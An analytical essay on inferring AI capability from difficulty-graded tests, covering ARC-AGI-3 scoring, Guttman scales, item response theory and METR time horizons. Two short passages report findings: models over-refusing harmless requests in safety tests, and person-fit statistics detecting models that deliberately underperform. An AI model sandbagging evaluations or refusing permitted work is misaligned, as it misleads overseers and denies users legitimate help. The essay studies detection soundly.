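A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer. The team watched replays to see where people got stuck and looked for levels where many players dropped out, often a sign of an unclear mechanic or an accidental jump in difficulty. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a game outside testers couldn't beat was too hard and had to be reworked. The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

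The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. The selection rule makes this almost inevitable. The figure means that each game can be solved by some people, but it doesn't measure how many. A game that only one person in ten can solve still has a 26 percent chance of being solved by at least two of ten players.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays of the 25 public games, or 42 percent. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. The developers made the public games easier than the other 110, for both people and AI, so the completion rate may well be lower on the games used for official scores.

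The number of levels each player completed is more informative than the share of players who finished the game. In cd82, eight of eleven players completed all six levels. None of the other three completed level 3, though at least two completed level 2, so everyone who solved level 3 finished the game. ARC Prize attributes this to a steep start, where players have to work out what the game is about, and not to overall difficulty. That seems right for the eight who finished. The other three never saw levels 4 to 6, so their results don't show how hard they would have found those levels.

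In other games, players stopped at different points. In lf52, which has ten levels, four players finished, four stopped after level 9, and the other three completed one level at most. In sp80, players dropped out throughout the game. Completing level 4 therefore means something different in each game. In cd82 no player stopped after level 4, while in sp80 most players never completed it.

The tutorial levels didn't always work. ARC Prize asks for games that people can pick up in less than a minute, but three of the ten people who played ka59 never completed its first level.

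Some of these people may simply have given up. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, far below the limit, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. Players earned $5 for each game they solved, so those who were stuck had some reason to move on to another game. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but someone who reasonably chose to quit a game would have stayed in the data as a failure.

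Tests that only AI systems take can have a steep start. *BabyTheorist* (2026) is a curriculum of eight levels in which a system must reach 80 percent to pass, and all the standard systems stalled within the first two. A system that was given the environment's basic operations cleared all eight levels in one mode, so much of the difficulty in that mode apparently lay in discovering those operations.

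The foundation calls its games "difficulty-calibrated". It used people to choose the games and to set a standard number of actions for each level, but it did not place the levels on a common scale of difficulty, as psychometric calibration would. Level 4 of one game may therefore be easier than level 2 of another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page fits a Rasch model to the results of only five AI models on the public games. It has no results from which to estimate the difficulty of 66 of the 183 levels, because the gate kept every model it covers from reaching them.

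### From actions to a score

The score has the name Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, the scorer ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and picks the median. If the number of people is even, it picks the slower of the two in the middle, so the third of four. This is the human baseline, *h*. If an AI completes the level in *a* actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

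An AI scores 1 if it takes as many actions as the baseline, 0.25 if it takes twice as many, and 0.01 if it takes ten times as many. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

The formula in the paper caps the ratio h / a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* confirms the figure in the text, stating that an AI can receive at most 1.15 for a level. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness that lets models inspect images of the games, also reports that the official scorer squares the ratio before applying the cap. An AI therefore reaches the maximum with 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline, rather than the 13 percent fewer that the printed formula would require.

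A game's score is an average of its level scores, with the level's number as its weight. In a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose an AI completes the first four levels and fails the last:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.133 |
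| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.431, so the AI scores 43.1 percent on this game. On level 1 the squared ratio is 1.56, but the cap reduces it to 1.15.

A second cap limits the score for the whole game to the combined weight of the completed levels, which is 10/15, or 66.7 percent, in this example. If the AI had reached the maximum on all four levels, the weighted average would have been 76.7 percent, and the cap would have cut it to 66.7 percent. The overall result is the plain average of the scores for all games.

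The paper uses five levels in its examples, although it requires at least six. The last level carries 6/21 of the weight (29 percent) in a game with six levels and 10/55 (18 percent) in a game with ten.

### The changes of April 2026

At launch, the baseline for a level was the performance of its second-best human player, and no level score could exceed 1. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes these rules. On 14 April 2026, the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median, raised the maximum level score to 1.15, and added the cap based on completed levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

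Luck was one reason for the new baseline. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player had any way of knowing. Someone who happened to choose well set a standard that others could not match by skill. On a level where the second-best player took 18 actions, the median player 30 and an AI 36, the change would raise the AI's score from 25 to 69 percent.

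The higher maximum addresses a different complaint. Under the old rule, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100 percent. In a game with five levels, a player who reached the maximum on the first four and scored 0.81 on the last would have received 93.7 percent. Now the weighted average is 103.7 percent, which the game's cap reduces to 100.

Since April, an AI can get 100 percent for a game without quite matching the median human on every level, although ARC Prize writes that an AI with a score of 100 percent has done so. If the AI has the maximum score on four levels out of five, it can take almost 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100 percent.

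According to the foundation, the changes shifted overall scores by half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is small for a system that scores 60 percent but large for frontier models, none of which had reached 1 percent at the time. ARC Prize didn't add the squaring and the level weights until 9 March, so scores from the 2025 preview aren't comparable with later ones either.

### What the scoring assumes about the levels

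The foundation weights each level by its number, which assumes that later levels are harder and should count for more. The results from cd82 fit this assumption poorly. Levels 4 to 6 carry 71 percent of the weight, yet everyone who reached them completed them. Level 3, where players got stuck, carries 14 percent. Under the two-parameter model, level 3 should get the most weight because it separated these eleven people most sharply. Eleven people are too few to base weights on, and the late levels might separate AI systems well. But the foundation could estimate the weights from results instead of fixing them in advance.

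An AI that fails level 3 also gets zero for every higher level, though it has never seen them. The zeros are reasonable as a scoring rule, since an AI shouldn't get credit for levels it hasn't completed, but they are weaker as evidence that it couldn't have completed them.

The baseline also gets stricter towards the end of a game, because it comes only from people who completed the level. Nearly everyone completes most first levels, so the median there is close to an ordinary player's result. Only 2 of 14 people completed the last level of bp35, and the baseline is the slower of their two results. An AI that played every level as well as the average person would therefore look worse on the late ones.

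The pseudonymous critic momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects to this selection and estimates that people would average 40 to 80 percent on the test. The foundation's own data support the point. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, so the number of levels each person completed limits their score. Even if everyone had played with perfect efficiency, the average for the 25 public games would be at most about 64 percent. An AI that scored 60 percent on them could well be better than the average participant.

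momom2 also complains that the squared penalty makes the score informative only near human performance. The foundation squares the ratio to devalue blind trial and error, which is a sensible aim for a test of learning efficiency. But the result is awkward to read as a statement about what a system can do. An AI that completes a whole six-level game with three times the human number of actions scores 11 percent. One that matches people on the first two levels and then fails scores 14 percent. A reader interested in capability would want to know that the lower-scoring system finished the game.

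In one full run on the public games, the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) completed 143 of the 183 levels, or 78 percent, but scored only 59.4 percent. It reached the maximum score on 62 percent of the levels it completed, so further improvement on those levels could not raise its score. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* recommends using level-by-level results to see where an agent is weak. These results are also more useful than the total score for judging a claim about capability.

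To save money, the foundation stops an AI that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It argues that the AI would have earned at most 4 percent for the level anyway. This overlooks that an AI stopped at level 2 also loses its chance at all later levels. The experiments in *VISTA* suggest that this loss is not negligible. Many runs ended at the official limits with games unfinished, and the score rose from 47.3 to 51.7 when the experimenters allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game. They relaxed both limits at once, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time.

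### A ladder that only goes up

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a very different difficulty ladder. Their AI agent plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck over a long series of fights and wins by beating the final boss. The game has eleven difficulty settings, A0 to A10, and each adds handicaps to those below it. The agent moves up one setting after a win and repeats the same setting after a defeat.

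Slay the Spire 2 has no tutorial, and its developer reports that people win only 16 percent of their runs at A0, the easiest setting. Levels in ARC-AGI-3 are parts of one game, which the player sees once, whereas each setting in Slay the Spire 2 is the entire game with new random cards. An evaluator can therefore repeat a setting many times and calculate a win rate.

The rule resembles a staircase procedure, but it never moves an agent down after a loss, so the agent doesn't settle at one level. Any agent with some chance of winning will eventually move up. An agent that wins 60 percent of its runs at every setting will reach about A6 after 10 runs, and one that wins 20 percent will reach it after about 30. A lucky win also raises the agent's level permanently.

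When the agent could update its written notes between runs, it reached A6 to A8, compared with A2 to A4 when it could not. These are the highest settings it attempted, so reaching A8 means it won at A7. Cheng and colleagues call this an endpoint, not a win rate. The series of runs varied in length, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the notes.

They measured reliability separately, with ten games per version of the agent, all at A0. The agent won three out of ten without stored strategy advice and six out of ten with it. A difference this large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37), and the true win rate for the version with three wins could be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. A run takes about 80 minutes, so ten games at each of the eleven settings would take nearly 150 hours per version, and the estimates would still be about as rough.

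## Whether passing a hard level implies passing the easier ones

An evaluator who infers what a test taker can do from "passed level 3, failed level 4" has to assume that the levels have the same order of difficulty for every taker. Taken strictly, this assumption means that anyone who passes a hard level also passes all the easier ones. A set of tasks with this property is called a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who developed the idea in the 1940s.

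On a perfect Guttman scale, the number of levels passed is enough to reconstruct every single result. A taker who passed three levels out of five must have passed levels 1, 2 and 3. Five levels allow 32 combinations of passes and failures, but only six of them fit the scale. In this invented example, three of the six takers break the order:

| Taker | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Violations |
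|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| Q | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0 |
| R | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| S | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| T | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| U | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3 |
| Number who pass | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

The table has 34 pairs of levels where a taker passed one and failed the other. In five of them (15 percent), the taker passed the harder level and failed the easier one, which is a violation.

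Guttman's own measure, the coefficient of reproducibility, is more lenient. It is 1 minus the share of results that would have to change for every row to fit the scale. R, T and U each need one change, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/30, or 0.90. That is the conventional minimum for accepting a set of tasks as a scale, even though half of these takers break the order. With these pass rates, the coefficient could not have fallen below 0.73, no matter which takers passed which levels.

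The totals in the bottom row fall at every step, so a designer who saw only those would think the order was confirmed. A gate would hide the violations. R would have stopped at level 3, and T and U at level 2, so nobody would have learned that U can pass level 5. Results from a gated ladder always form a perfect Guttman scale, because takers never attempt anything above their first failure.

Takers sometimes pass a hard level and fail an easier one by luck. If the Rasch model holds exactly and two levels are one point apart in difficulty, 27 percent of takers who pass only one of them will pass the harder one. With a gap of three points, 5 percent will. The assumption is therefore reasonable only as a claim about chances, namely that every taker's chance of success falls from each level to the next. A taker who repeatedly fails level 2 and passes level 5 refutes this claim, though a single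 surprising pass doesn't.

### Harder, required or helpful

People who say that task A "comes before" task B may mean any of three things:

- Difficulty: takers fail B more often than A.
- Prerequisite: B requires the skills that A requires.
- Transfer: learning A helps in learning B.

A person can answer a harder question without being able to answer an easier one. More people know the capital of France than the capital of Burkina Faso, for example, but someone can know the second without the first. One skill can also make another easier to learn without being a prerequisite for it. Knowing Spanish helps with learning Italian, but many people learn Italian without it.

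A task is at least as hard as its prerequisites. If long division requires subtraction, people who can't subtract can't do long division either, so long division can't have the higher pass rate, apart from the effects of lucky guesses and careless slips. But pass rates alone can't show that one task requires another.

An evaluator who skips level 5 because a model failed level 2 is assuming that level 2 is a prerequisite for level 5. If level 5 is only harder for most takers, the model will probably fail it but could still pass. Transfer concerns what the model might learn later, so it isn't relevant here.

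### Branching paths

Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, is a mathematical model of prerequisites. It represents what a learner knows as a set, called a knowledge state, which must contain the prerequisites of everything in it.

Suppose subtraction and multiplication both require addition, and long division requires all three. Of the 16 possible sets of these four skills, six are valid states: nothing, addition alone, addition with subtraction, addition with multiplication, those three together, and all four. A learner can get from addition to long division by two routes, depending on whether subtraction or multiplication comes first. A learner who has mastered only addition and subtraction is neither ahead of nor behind one who has mastered only addition and multiplication.

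In a knowledge space, a learner who fails multiplication is assumed to be unable to do long division but may still be able to subtract. If the skills were arranged in a single sequence of addition, multiplication, subtraction and long division, failing multiplication would rule out both subtraction and long division. The tutoring program ALEKS uses knowledge spaces to work out which topics a student is ready to learn next.

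The drawback is that someone has to find the prerequisites, either by asking experts or by analysing which combinations of answers occur. Later versions of the theory also allow for lucky guesses and careless errors, since otherwise a single slip could give a learner a combination of results that the theory rules out.

### Seven kinds of arithmetic problem

Nyamsuren and colleagues tried a simpler approach with Math Garden, the Dutch arithmetic website, by starting from its difficulty ratings. In one of its games, a child has to make a target number out of a few given numbers. They took 230 problems with two given numbers and sorted them by the operation that solves them (the examples here are only illustrations):

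| Operation | Example | Problems | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7 + 2 | 22 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 7 × 2 | 54 | 24.18 | 5.07 |
| Subtraction | 7 − 2 | 71 | 24.31 | 0.86 |
| Larger divided by smaller | 8 / 2 | 44 | 32.19 | 0.44 |
| Smaller divided by larger | 2 / 8 | 9 | 35.61 | 0.21 |
| Larger to the power of smaller | 7² | 25 | 37.05 | 1.53 |
| Smaller to the power of larger | 2⁷ | 5 | 45.17 | 0.28 |

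The steps in difficulty are very uneven. Multiplication and subtraction are only 0.13 points apart, while addition is almost 21 points below both. Division and the hardest powers each come after a gap of about 8 points. If these were ordinary Rasch units, a child with a 50% chance of solving an addition problem would solve about one in a billion multiplication problems. The ratings are presumably on a stretched scale, so only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

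Multiplication doesn't have a single place on the difficulty ladder because its problems vary so much. One standard deviation around their mean rating runs from about 19 to 29, so some must be far easier than a typical subtraction problem and others far harder. For example, 10 × 10 is easier than 7 × 8.

Nyamsuren and colleagues gave multiplication and subtraction the same rank and derived ten possible paths through 16 states. Their diagram branches because the game may offer either of two equally difficult categories first, or send a child back to easier problems after a failure. Branches in a knowledge space, which the diagram resembles, have a different origin. The ratings don't show whether a child needs subtraction to work out powers. Nyamsuren and colleagues leave prerequisites to future work, although they think it safe to assume that children must learn one kind of division before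 the other.

One of their suggestions for breaking the tie is to make either multiplication or subtraction artificially harder. The categories would then form a single order from easy to hard, but that order would come from the designer's adjustment and not from anything about arithmetic.

In problems with three given numbers, difficulty can depend heavily on the solver's strategy. With 2, 5 and 10, a child can make 13 as 10 + 5 − 2 and 7 as 10 − 5 + 2. Both need one addition and one subtraction, but problems of the second kind are harder for children. Nyamsuren and colleagues explain that children tend to start with the two largest numbers and prefer to add them. A program that tried every combination wouldn't have this preference, so the two problems might be equally easy for it.

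### Falling averages in tests of AI

In *Agentick*, the set of 37 tasks for AI agents, the average success of each of the four agents falls with every step up in difficulty. These averages fit the assumption, but they don't show that any single agent does worse at each harder level on every task. The bottom row of the table of takers P to U had the same limitation.

One of the four, a reinforcement-learning agent, shows this. It has complete learning curves at all four levels for 21 tasks, and its success kept the intended order on 17 of them. The exceptions may be partly noise, since each point on the curves comes from single test runs that *Agentick* then smooths. The agent is also made up of 148 separately trained networks, one for each task at each level, so the network that failed an easy version was never trained on the hard one.

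The labels are also a poor guide to how difficult one task is compared with another. GPT-5 mini succeeds in 49 percent of runs on the easy setting, averaged over all tasks, but at least 96 percent of the time on the hard setting of a task about discovering combinations of tools. GPT-5 mini and two other commercial models never succeed on five hard reasoning tasks. The models also differ in which hard tasks they do well on. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeds 76 percent of the time on a hard resource-management task, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5 mini, although GPT-5 mini does better on most of the hard navigation tasks.

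Other tests show the same overall decline. *Anchor* (2026) uses a program to generate business-software tasks at three difficulty levels. Coding agents solved 70.5 percent of the easy tasks in at least one of five attempts, and 22.3 percent of the hard ones. Agents that worked through a browser or a computer screen did worse, but their success rates also fell as the tasks got harder, as did those of every model in every harness.

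*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can turn programming-contest problems into formal specifications. Success again falls as the contest's difficulty ratings rise, from 90 percent on the easiest problems to 50 percent near the top for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model still fails one in ten of the easiest problems. If an evaluator gave it one problem from each end, and the results were independent, it would pass the hard one and fail the easy one 5 percent of the time.

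### Models that fail easy tasks and pass hard ones

Researchers often call AI abilities jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, where a small change in wording can turn success into failure. This idea is hard to test because when a system appears to pass a hard level but fail an easier one, there can be several causes.

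In *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), four models averaged 53.2 points on easy tasks, 59.0 on medium ones and 61.0 on hard ones. All four seemed to get better as the tasks got harder because the scoring favoured long, structured answers, and hard tasks produce more of those.

The designer may also have mislabelled the levels. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) tested agents on the administration of computer networks. Capable models solved a "hard" task about copying domain-name records 98 to 100 percent of the time, while most of the smaller models failed another hard task, finding the smallest set of subnetworks. Llama 3.1 succeeded only 10 and 33 percent of the time on two "easy" tasks that required comparisons. If the copying task is easy for all models, the designers can move it to a lower level. The assumption that passing a hard level implies passing the easier ones would break only if the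 order of difficulty differed between models, and these results don't establish that it does.

A better design pairs each hard question with an easier one that a model should be able to solve if it can solve the hard one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) used such pairs to measure how often a model that solved the hard question also solved the easier one. The rate for GPT-4, a strong model at the time, was 92.2 percent. Irrelevant information and misread questions caused some of its failures. Stronger models were usually more consistent.

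In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Someone ranking the puzzles by number of moves would have predicted the opposite. The number of moves seems to be a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, even if it works within one.

Familiarity may be part of the explanation. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found only a weak link between failures on three programming tests and the complexity of the code needed. Some models mistook an unusual task for a common one. For example, when asked to detect nested brackets, they solved the better-known problem of checking whether brackets are balanced. A model can therefore fail an easy task because it resembles a problem the model has seen many times.

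### A direct check of prerequisites

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, applied knowledge space theory to eight language models and 18,066 learners. They used 4,118 school mathematics questions and the prerequisites in New York State's curriculum standards. A language model matched each question to the skills it required. Question A counted as a prerequisite of question B if every skill A required was a prerequisite of some skill B required. Questions had 16 prerequisites on average.

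For each correct answer, Cui and colleagues calculated the share of prerequisite questions that the same test taker had also answered correctly. If a taker's errors fell on questions at random, this share would be close to the taker's overall accuracy:

| Test taker | Accuracy | Prerequisites also correct | Correct answers with every prerequisite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
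| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |

The first two columns of numbers show that learners did far better on the prerequisites of questions they had solved than on questions in general. For the three models, the difference was about one percentage point. Knowing that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved a question was almost no help in predicting whether it had solved the more basic ones.

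Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, but that comparison is less reliable because models answered every question, while learners attempted only some. If the calculation leaves out questions a learner never tried, learners had fewer prerequisites to get right. A learner with five prerequisites and an independent 93.6 percent chance of getting each one right would get all five right 72 percent of the time, close to the figure in the table. When the researchers used only questions whose skills they had checked by hand, the average number of prerequisites fell to about eight, and the figures rose to 81.6 percent for learners and 55.7 percent for the best model.

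Bad translations or strict rules about the form of an answer could also explain some of the models' errors. The models worked from an English translation of the questions, and it is odd that a model as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16 percent of school mathematics. Errors with these causes would have nothing to do with prerequisites, and they would bring the figures in the first two columns closer together. The study is good evidence that models' results don't follow the curriculum's order, but weaker evidence about why.

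Cui and colleagues also tested something close to transfer by putting three solved examples before a question and varying the kind of example. Solved prerequisite questions changed accuracy by between −0.56 and +0.70 percentage points in the three Qwen models they single out. Examples of the same skill, or merely similar questions, helped more. But reading an example isn't the same as learning a skill, and a model that already solves nine questions in ten has little room to improve.

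The third test measured whether stronger test takers can do everything that weaker ones can. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete inclusion, the pair of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.38. GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered about 91 percent of the questions Claude got right, compared with 85 percent expected by chance. Groups of weak, medium and strong learners scored close to 1. The comparison favors people, because averaging over thousands of learners removes the individual quirks that remain in a single model's results.

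A small experiment shows how such gaps could arise even when one task builds on another. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks on a prediction task. The correct prediction depends on one of five sums computed in a more basic task and on a condition carried over from earlier steps. The networks predicted almost perfectly on ordinary inputs but learned only parts of the basic task. On specially constructed inputs, their probabilities could be wrong by about 0.25. Training rewarded good predictions, which did not require mastering every part of the basic task. Whether large models behave like this is an open question.

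A model may also pass a separate level for each skill but fail the level that combines them. *STaD* (2026) breaks problems into their component skills and finds that a model may manage a skill alone but not in combination with others.

### More than one ability

If test takers differ in more than one ability, the order in which they find levels difficult can also differ, even without luck or scoring errors. Suppose level A requires only knowledge and level B only planning. One model has an ability of 2 in knowledge and −1 in planning, and another has the reverse. With difficulties of 0 for A and 1 for B, the Rasch formula gives the first model an 88 percent chance of passing A and a 12 percent chance of passing B. The second model has a 27 percent chance on A and 73 percent on B. The two models therefore have stable but opposite orders of difficulty.

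Multidimensional item response theory gives each taker several abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which argues that models have two distinct planning abilities, explains two ways to combine them. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up before the formula turns them into a chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are their weights, and d is the difficulty. In a noncompensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the chances multiply:

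P = P₁ × P₂

If a level requires both knowledge and planning, and all difficulties are 0 and all weights are 1, a model with abilities of 2 and −1 has a 73 percent chance of passing under the compensatory formula and a 24 percent chance under the noncompensatory one. The noncompensatory formula seems more realistic for a task such as breaking into a network and then removing data unnoticed, because skill at one part can't make up for a lack of skill at the other.

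Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026, other researchers tried to place people on the same scale, from average members of the public to committees of experts. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent both orders of difficulty, so for the one-scale version the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

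They then fitted four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did. Models scored above every group of people on scientific knowledge, but experts scored above the models on abstract reasoning. The experts' lead has probably shrunk since, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the autumn.

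The four abilities shouldn't be taken too literally. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that newer models in a family are usually better. Even then, four of ten runs placed the groups of people differently. More than one scale is clearly needed to describe the data, but it's unclear how many.

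### The case for one general ability

A single scale works surprisingly well when only models are compared. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that is good at coding is usually also good at mathematics.

Factor analysis and related methods estimate how much of the variation between models a single common quantity can explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks, and finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*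 gives about half for a broader collection. It also finds a second, much weaker component that distinguishes models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models.

A test can measure more than one ability even when the extra ones hardly matter. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined a large multiple-choice exam and found that a model with two abilities predicted hidden answers better than a model with one. But the two abilities correlated at 0.965, and the improvement was tiny when spread over more than 700,000 answers. For most purposes, an evaluator could treat that exam as measuring one ability.

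This evidence supports ranking the models more than it supports ordering the levels. Even with a correlation of 0.73, two randomly chosen models will swap places between two benchmarks about 23 percent of the time, if scores roughly follow a bell curve. More importantly, the correlations concern total scores. Two models can have high totals on every benchmark and still miss different easy questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini did in mathematics.

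The reason for the correlations also matters. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But under the contingent explanation, a developer who trained a model mainly for hacking could produce one that passes high levels of a hacking ladder and fails low levels on other ladders. Past correlations would predict that model's results poorly, and it is the kind of model evaluators most want to understand.

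Safety tests fit a single scale less well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight of them and found that one factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so doing better on one test often meant doing worse on another. Within each test, tasks also differed widely in discrimination. In the two-parameter model, such differences can make the order of difficulty change with the level of ability, even when all the tasks measure the same ability.

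### What a ladder can still do

Even if passing a hard level doesn't imply passing the easier ones, the levels are still useful for comparing models' average success rates. If each level contains many tasks, the success rate at each level shows whether a new model is better than the last one and roughly where it starts to fail often. *Agentick* and *Anchor* support this use well. But the evaluator has to run all the levels and report every rate, not only the highest level passed.

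If a model repeatedly completes level 5 tasks but fails at level 2, its level 5 pass is still evidence that it can do level 5 tasks. However, that pass can't replace a test at level 2. A hospital that wanted a system for both routine and difficult cases would have to test the routine ones separately.

It is safe to predict that a model will fail an untested level only if that level includes, as a necessary step, a lower level the model has failed. For example, a model that can't get into a network by any means can't steal data from inside it. But failing an exercise that tests one way in doesn't show that the model can't get in, because it may know another. Where the levels draw on different skills, several short series of levels are better than one long series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends that forecasts track several dimensions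 of capability instead of a single threshold.

Violations of this order can help identify models that may be holding back. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a taker's pattern of results is, given the taker's estimated ability and the difficulty of each task. A model that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones gets an unusual value even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave more cautiously on some of the questions in a safety test, and the statistic flagged at least 80 percent of these runs, at a threshold set to flag 10 percent of ordinary models. A flagged model may simply have an unusual mix of abilities, so someone still has to look at the tasks it failed.

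## Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The second assumption in inferring capability from levels is that difficulty measured on one group holds for another. This assumption is most doubtful when one group is people and the other is language models.

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that gives an idea of how far difficulty for models can differ from difficulty for people. In 2024, researchers had 65 language models answer test questions as stand-ins for students, and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers. These estimates correlated at only 0.35 with the established difficulties, so they accounted for about 12 percent of the variation. Newer models would make different mistakes, but not necessarily mistakes more like those people make.

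### When the same task is harder for one group

A test has measurement invariance if takers of equal ability have the same chance of passing each task, whichever group they belong to. A task that breaks this rule shows what psychometricians call differential item functioning. A difference in pass rates alone doesn't establish this, since ten-year-olds may pass fewer arithmetic tasks than twelve-year-olds only because they know less arithmetic. To check a task, researchers match takers from the two groups on their results in the other tasks and compare how often the matched takers pass this one.

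In this invented example, equal numbers of people and models have an ability of 0 according to the rest of the test:

| Task | People who pass | Models that pass | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Difficulty from pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle game | 88% | 12% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Name the enzyme that a rare drug blocks | 12% | 88% | 2 | −2 | 0 |

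An evaluator who based difficulty levels on people would expect these models to solve the puzzle easily and get stuck on the enzyme. Pooling the results is in a way worse, because the two tasks then look equally hard, which they are for neither group. The pattern can also change quickly, as the rise in AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

This kind of analysis has to assume that at least some tasks, called anchors, are equally hard for both groups. Without that assumption, if every task on a test were one point harder for models than for people, the results would look exactly as if the tasks were equally hard for both and the models were one point less able. With two groups of pupils, the assumption is usually reasonable for most of the test. There is no agreed set of anchors for people and AI, so a statement such as "this task is unusually hard for models" always depends on which other tasks the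 evaluator compared it with.

Evaluators can grade the difficulty of tasks for AI using people's results, other models' results, ratings of what each task demands, or a language model's guess.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the human task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

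METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time. Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

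ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here P is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The chance is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 3, β is 0.6 and *t* is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. This imaginary model would succeed on 86 percent of 4-minute tasks and 23 percent of 128-minute tasks. Its horizon for 80 percent success would be about 6 minutes.

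The best models' horizons have become too long for METR's original tasks to measure well. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that models had nearly saturated it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

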